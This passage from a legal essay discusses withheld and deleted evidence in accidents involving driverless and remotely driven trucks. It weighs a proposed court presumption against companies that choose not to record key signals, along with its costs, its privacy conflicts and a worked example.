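Withheld evidence is the easiest problem to deal with. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. A modern court can reason similarly about a company that refuses to hand over a file, but someone must first show that the file exists. The companies in the Cruise crash and the Benavides case did not admit at first that they were withholding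 evidence.

A submission to the Bundestag on the draft German rules for driverless vehicles favoured having a neutral body collect and store the data and pass them to authorised recipients in anonymised form. A company could not then withhold data that the neutral body already held. An injured person would still need a way to get the data on their own accident, and anonymised data may not allow that.

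Deleted logs are harder to judge because the reason for the deletion matters. A company that deletes a log after hearing about an injury deserves suspicion, but one that deletes it on schedule, without having heard of any accident, may only have been obeying data-protection law. The directive's wording does not clearly distinguish between these cases, so the outcome will depend largely on national courts.

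When nobody is required to keep a record, the existing rules can favour the manufacturer that saves less data. Suppose two manufacturers sell trucks with the same fault. One saves a list of detected people, and the other saves only flags. After identical accidents, the first must disclose a list that may lose it the case, while the second has no such list to disclose. The EU presumption for cases that are difficult to prove reduces this advantage, but the injured worker still has to show that a defect was likely.

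### Should a court presume against the party that did not record?

One remedy would be to presume a disputed fact against any party that could have recorded it and did not. The case for this is strong when recording would have been cheap. An injured worker can't fit a recorder to somebody else's truck, but the manufacturer can save a few hundred bytes per second at almost no cost, and it knows which signals would reveal a fault. The rule would give companies a reason to record those signals before regulators require it.

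The main objection is that a court applying the rule can find against companies that did nothing wrong. If a company never records a signal in any of its trucks, the signal's absence is not evidence of who was at fault in a particular accident. The presumption would then penalize the company for poor record-keeping, possibly by millions of euros.

The costs would also fall unevenly. If designing and testing a recorder costs €300,000 whatever the size of the fleet, a company with 3,000 trucks pays €100 per truck and one with three trucks pays €100,000 per truck. A small haulage company often can't change the recorder anyway, because the manufacturer controls the software. The directive makes only a narrow concession to small software companies. They can agree by contract that a manufacturer that uses their software will not recover its losses from them, but an injured person can still sue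 them.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because almost any company "could have recorded" more by adding another camera. Its lawyers would advise it to film every driver and remote worker all day, and to keep the footage for as long as anyone might sue. That would conflict with the duty to collect no more personal data than necessary, and with rules such as Germany's six-month limit.

A narrower presumption would probably keep most of the benefit. It would cover only a published list of signals, such as who or what gave each command, what the software detected and which picture the remote driver saw, and would exclude video of people's faces and conversations. It would apply to the company that chose what the recorder saves, which would often protect a small haulier. It would not apply if that company saved everything on the list and deleted it on time. It should never help to convict someone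 of a crime, since the prosecution has to prove its case.

In the worked case, the company that ran the desk chose not to save the remote driver's picture, so a civil court would presume that the picture did not show the worker clearly. If the company tried to recover its losses from the remote driver, it would have to prove that she had a usable view. The court would also presume that the software had failed to detect the worker. The manufacturer could rebut that by showing that the same version of the software reliably detected a man in the same place in a reconstruction of the road works. It would then have to explain why the truck didn't slow down.
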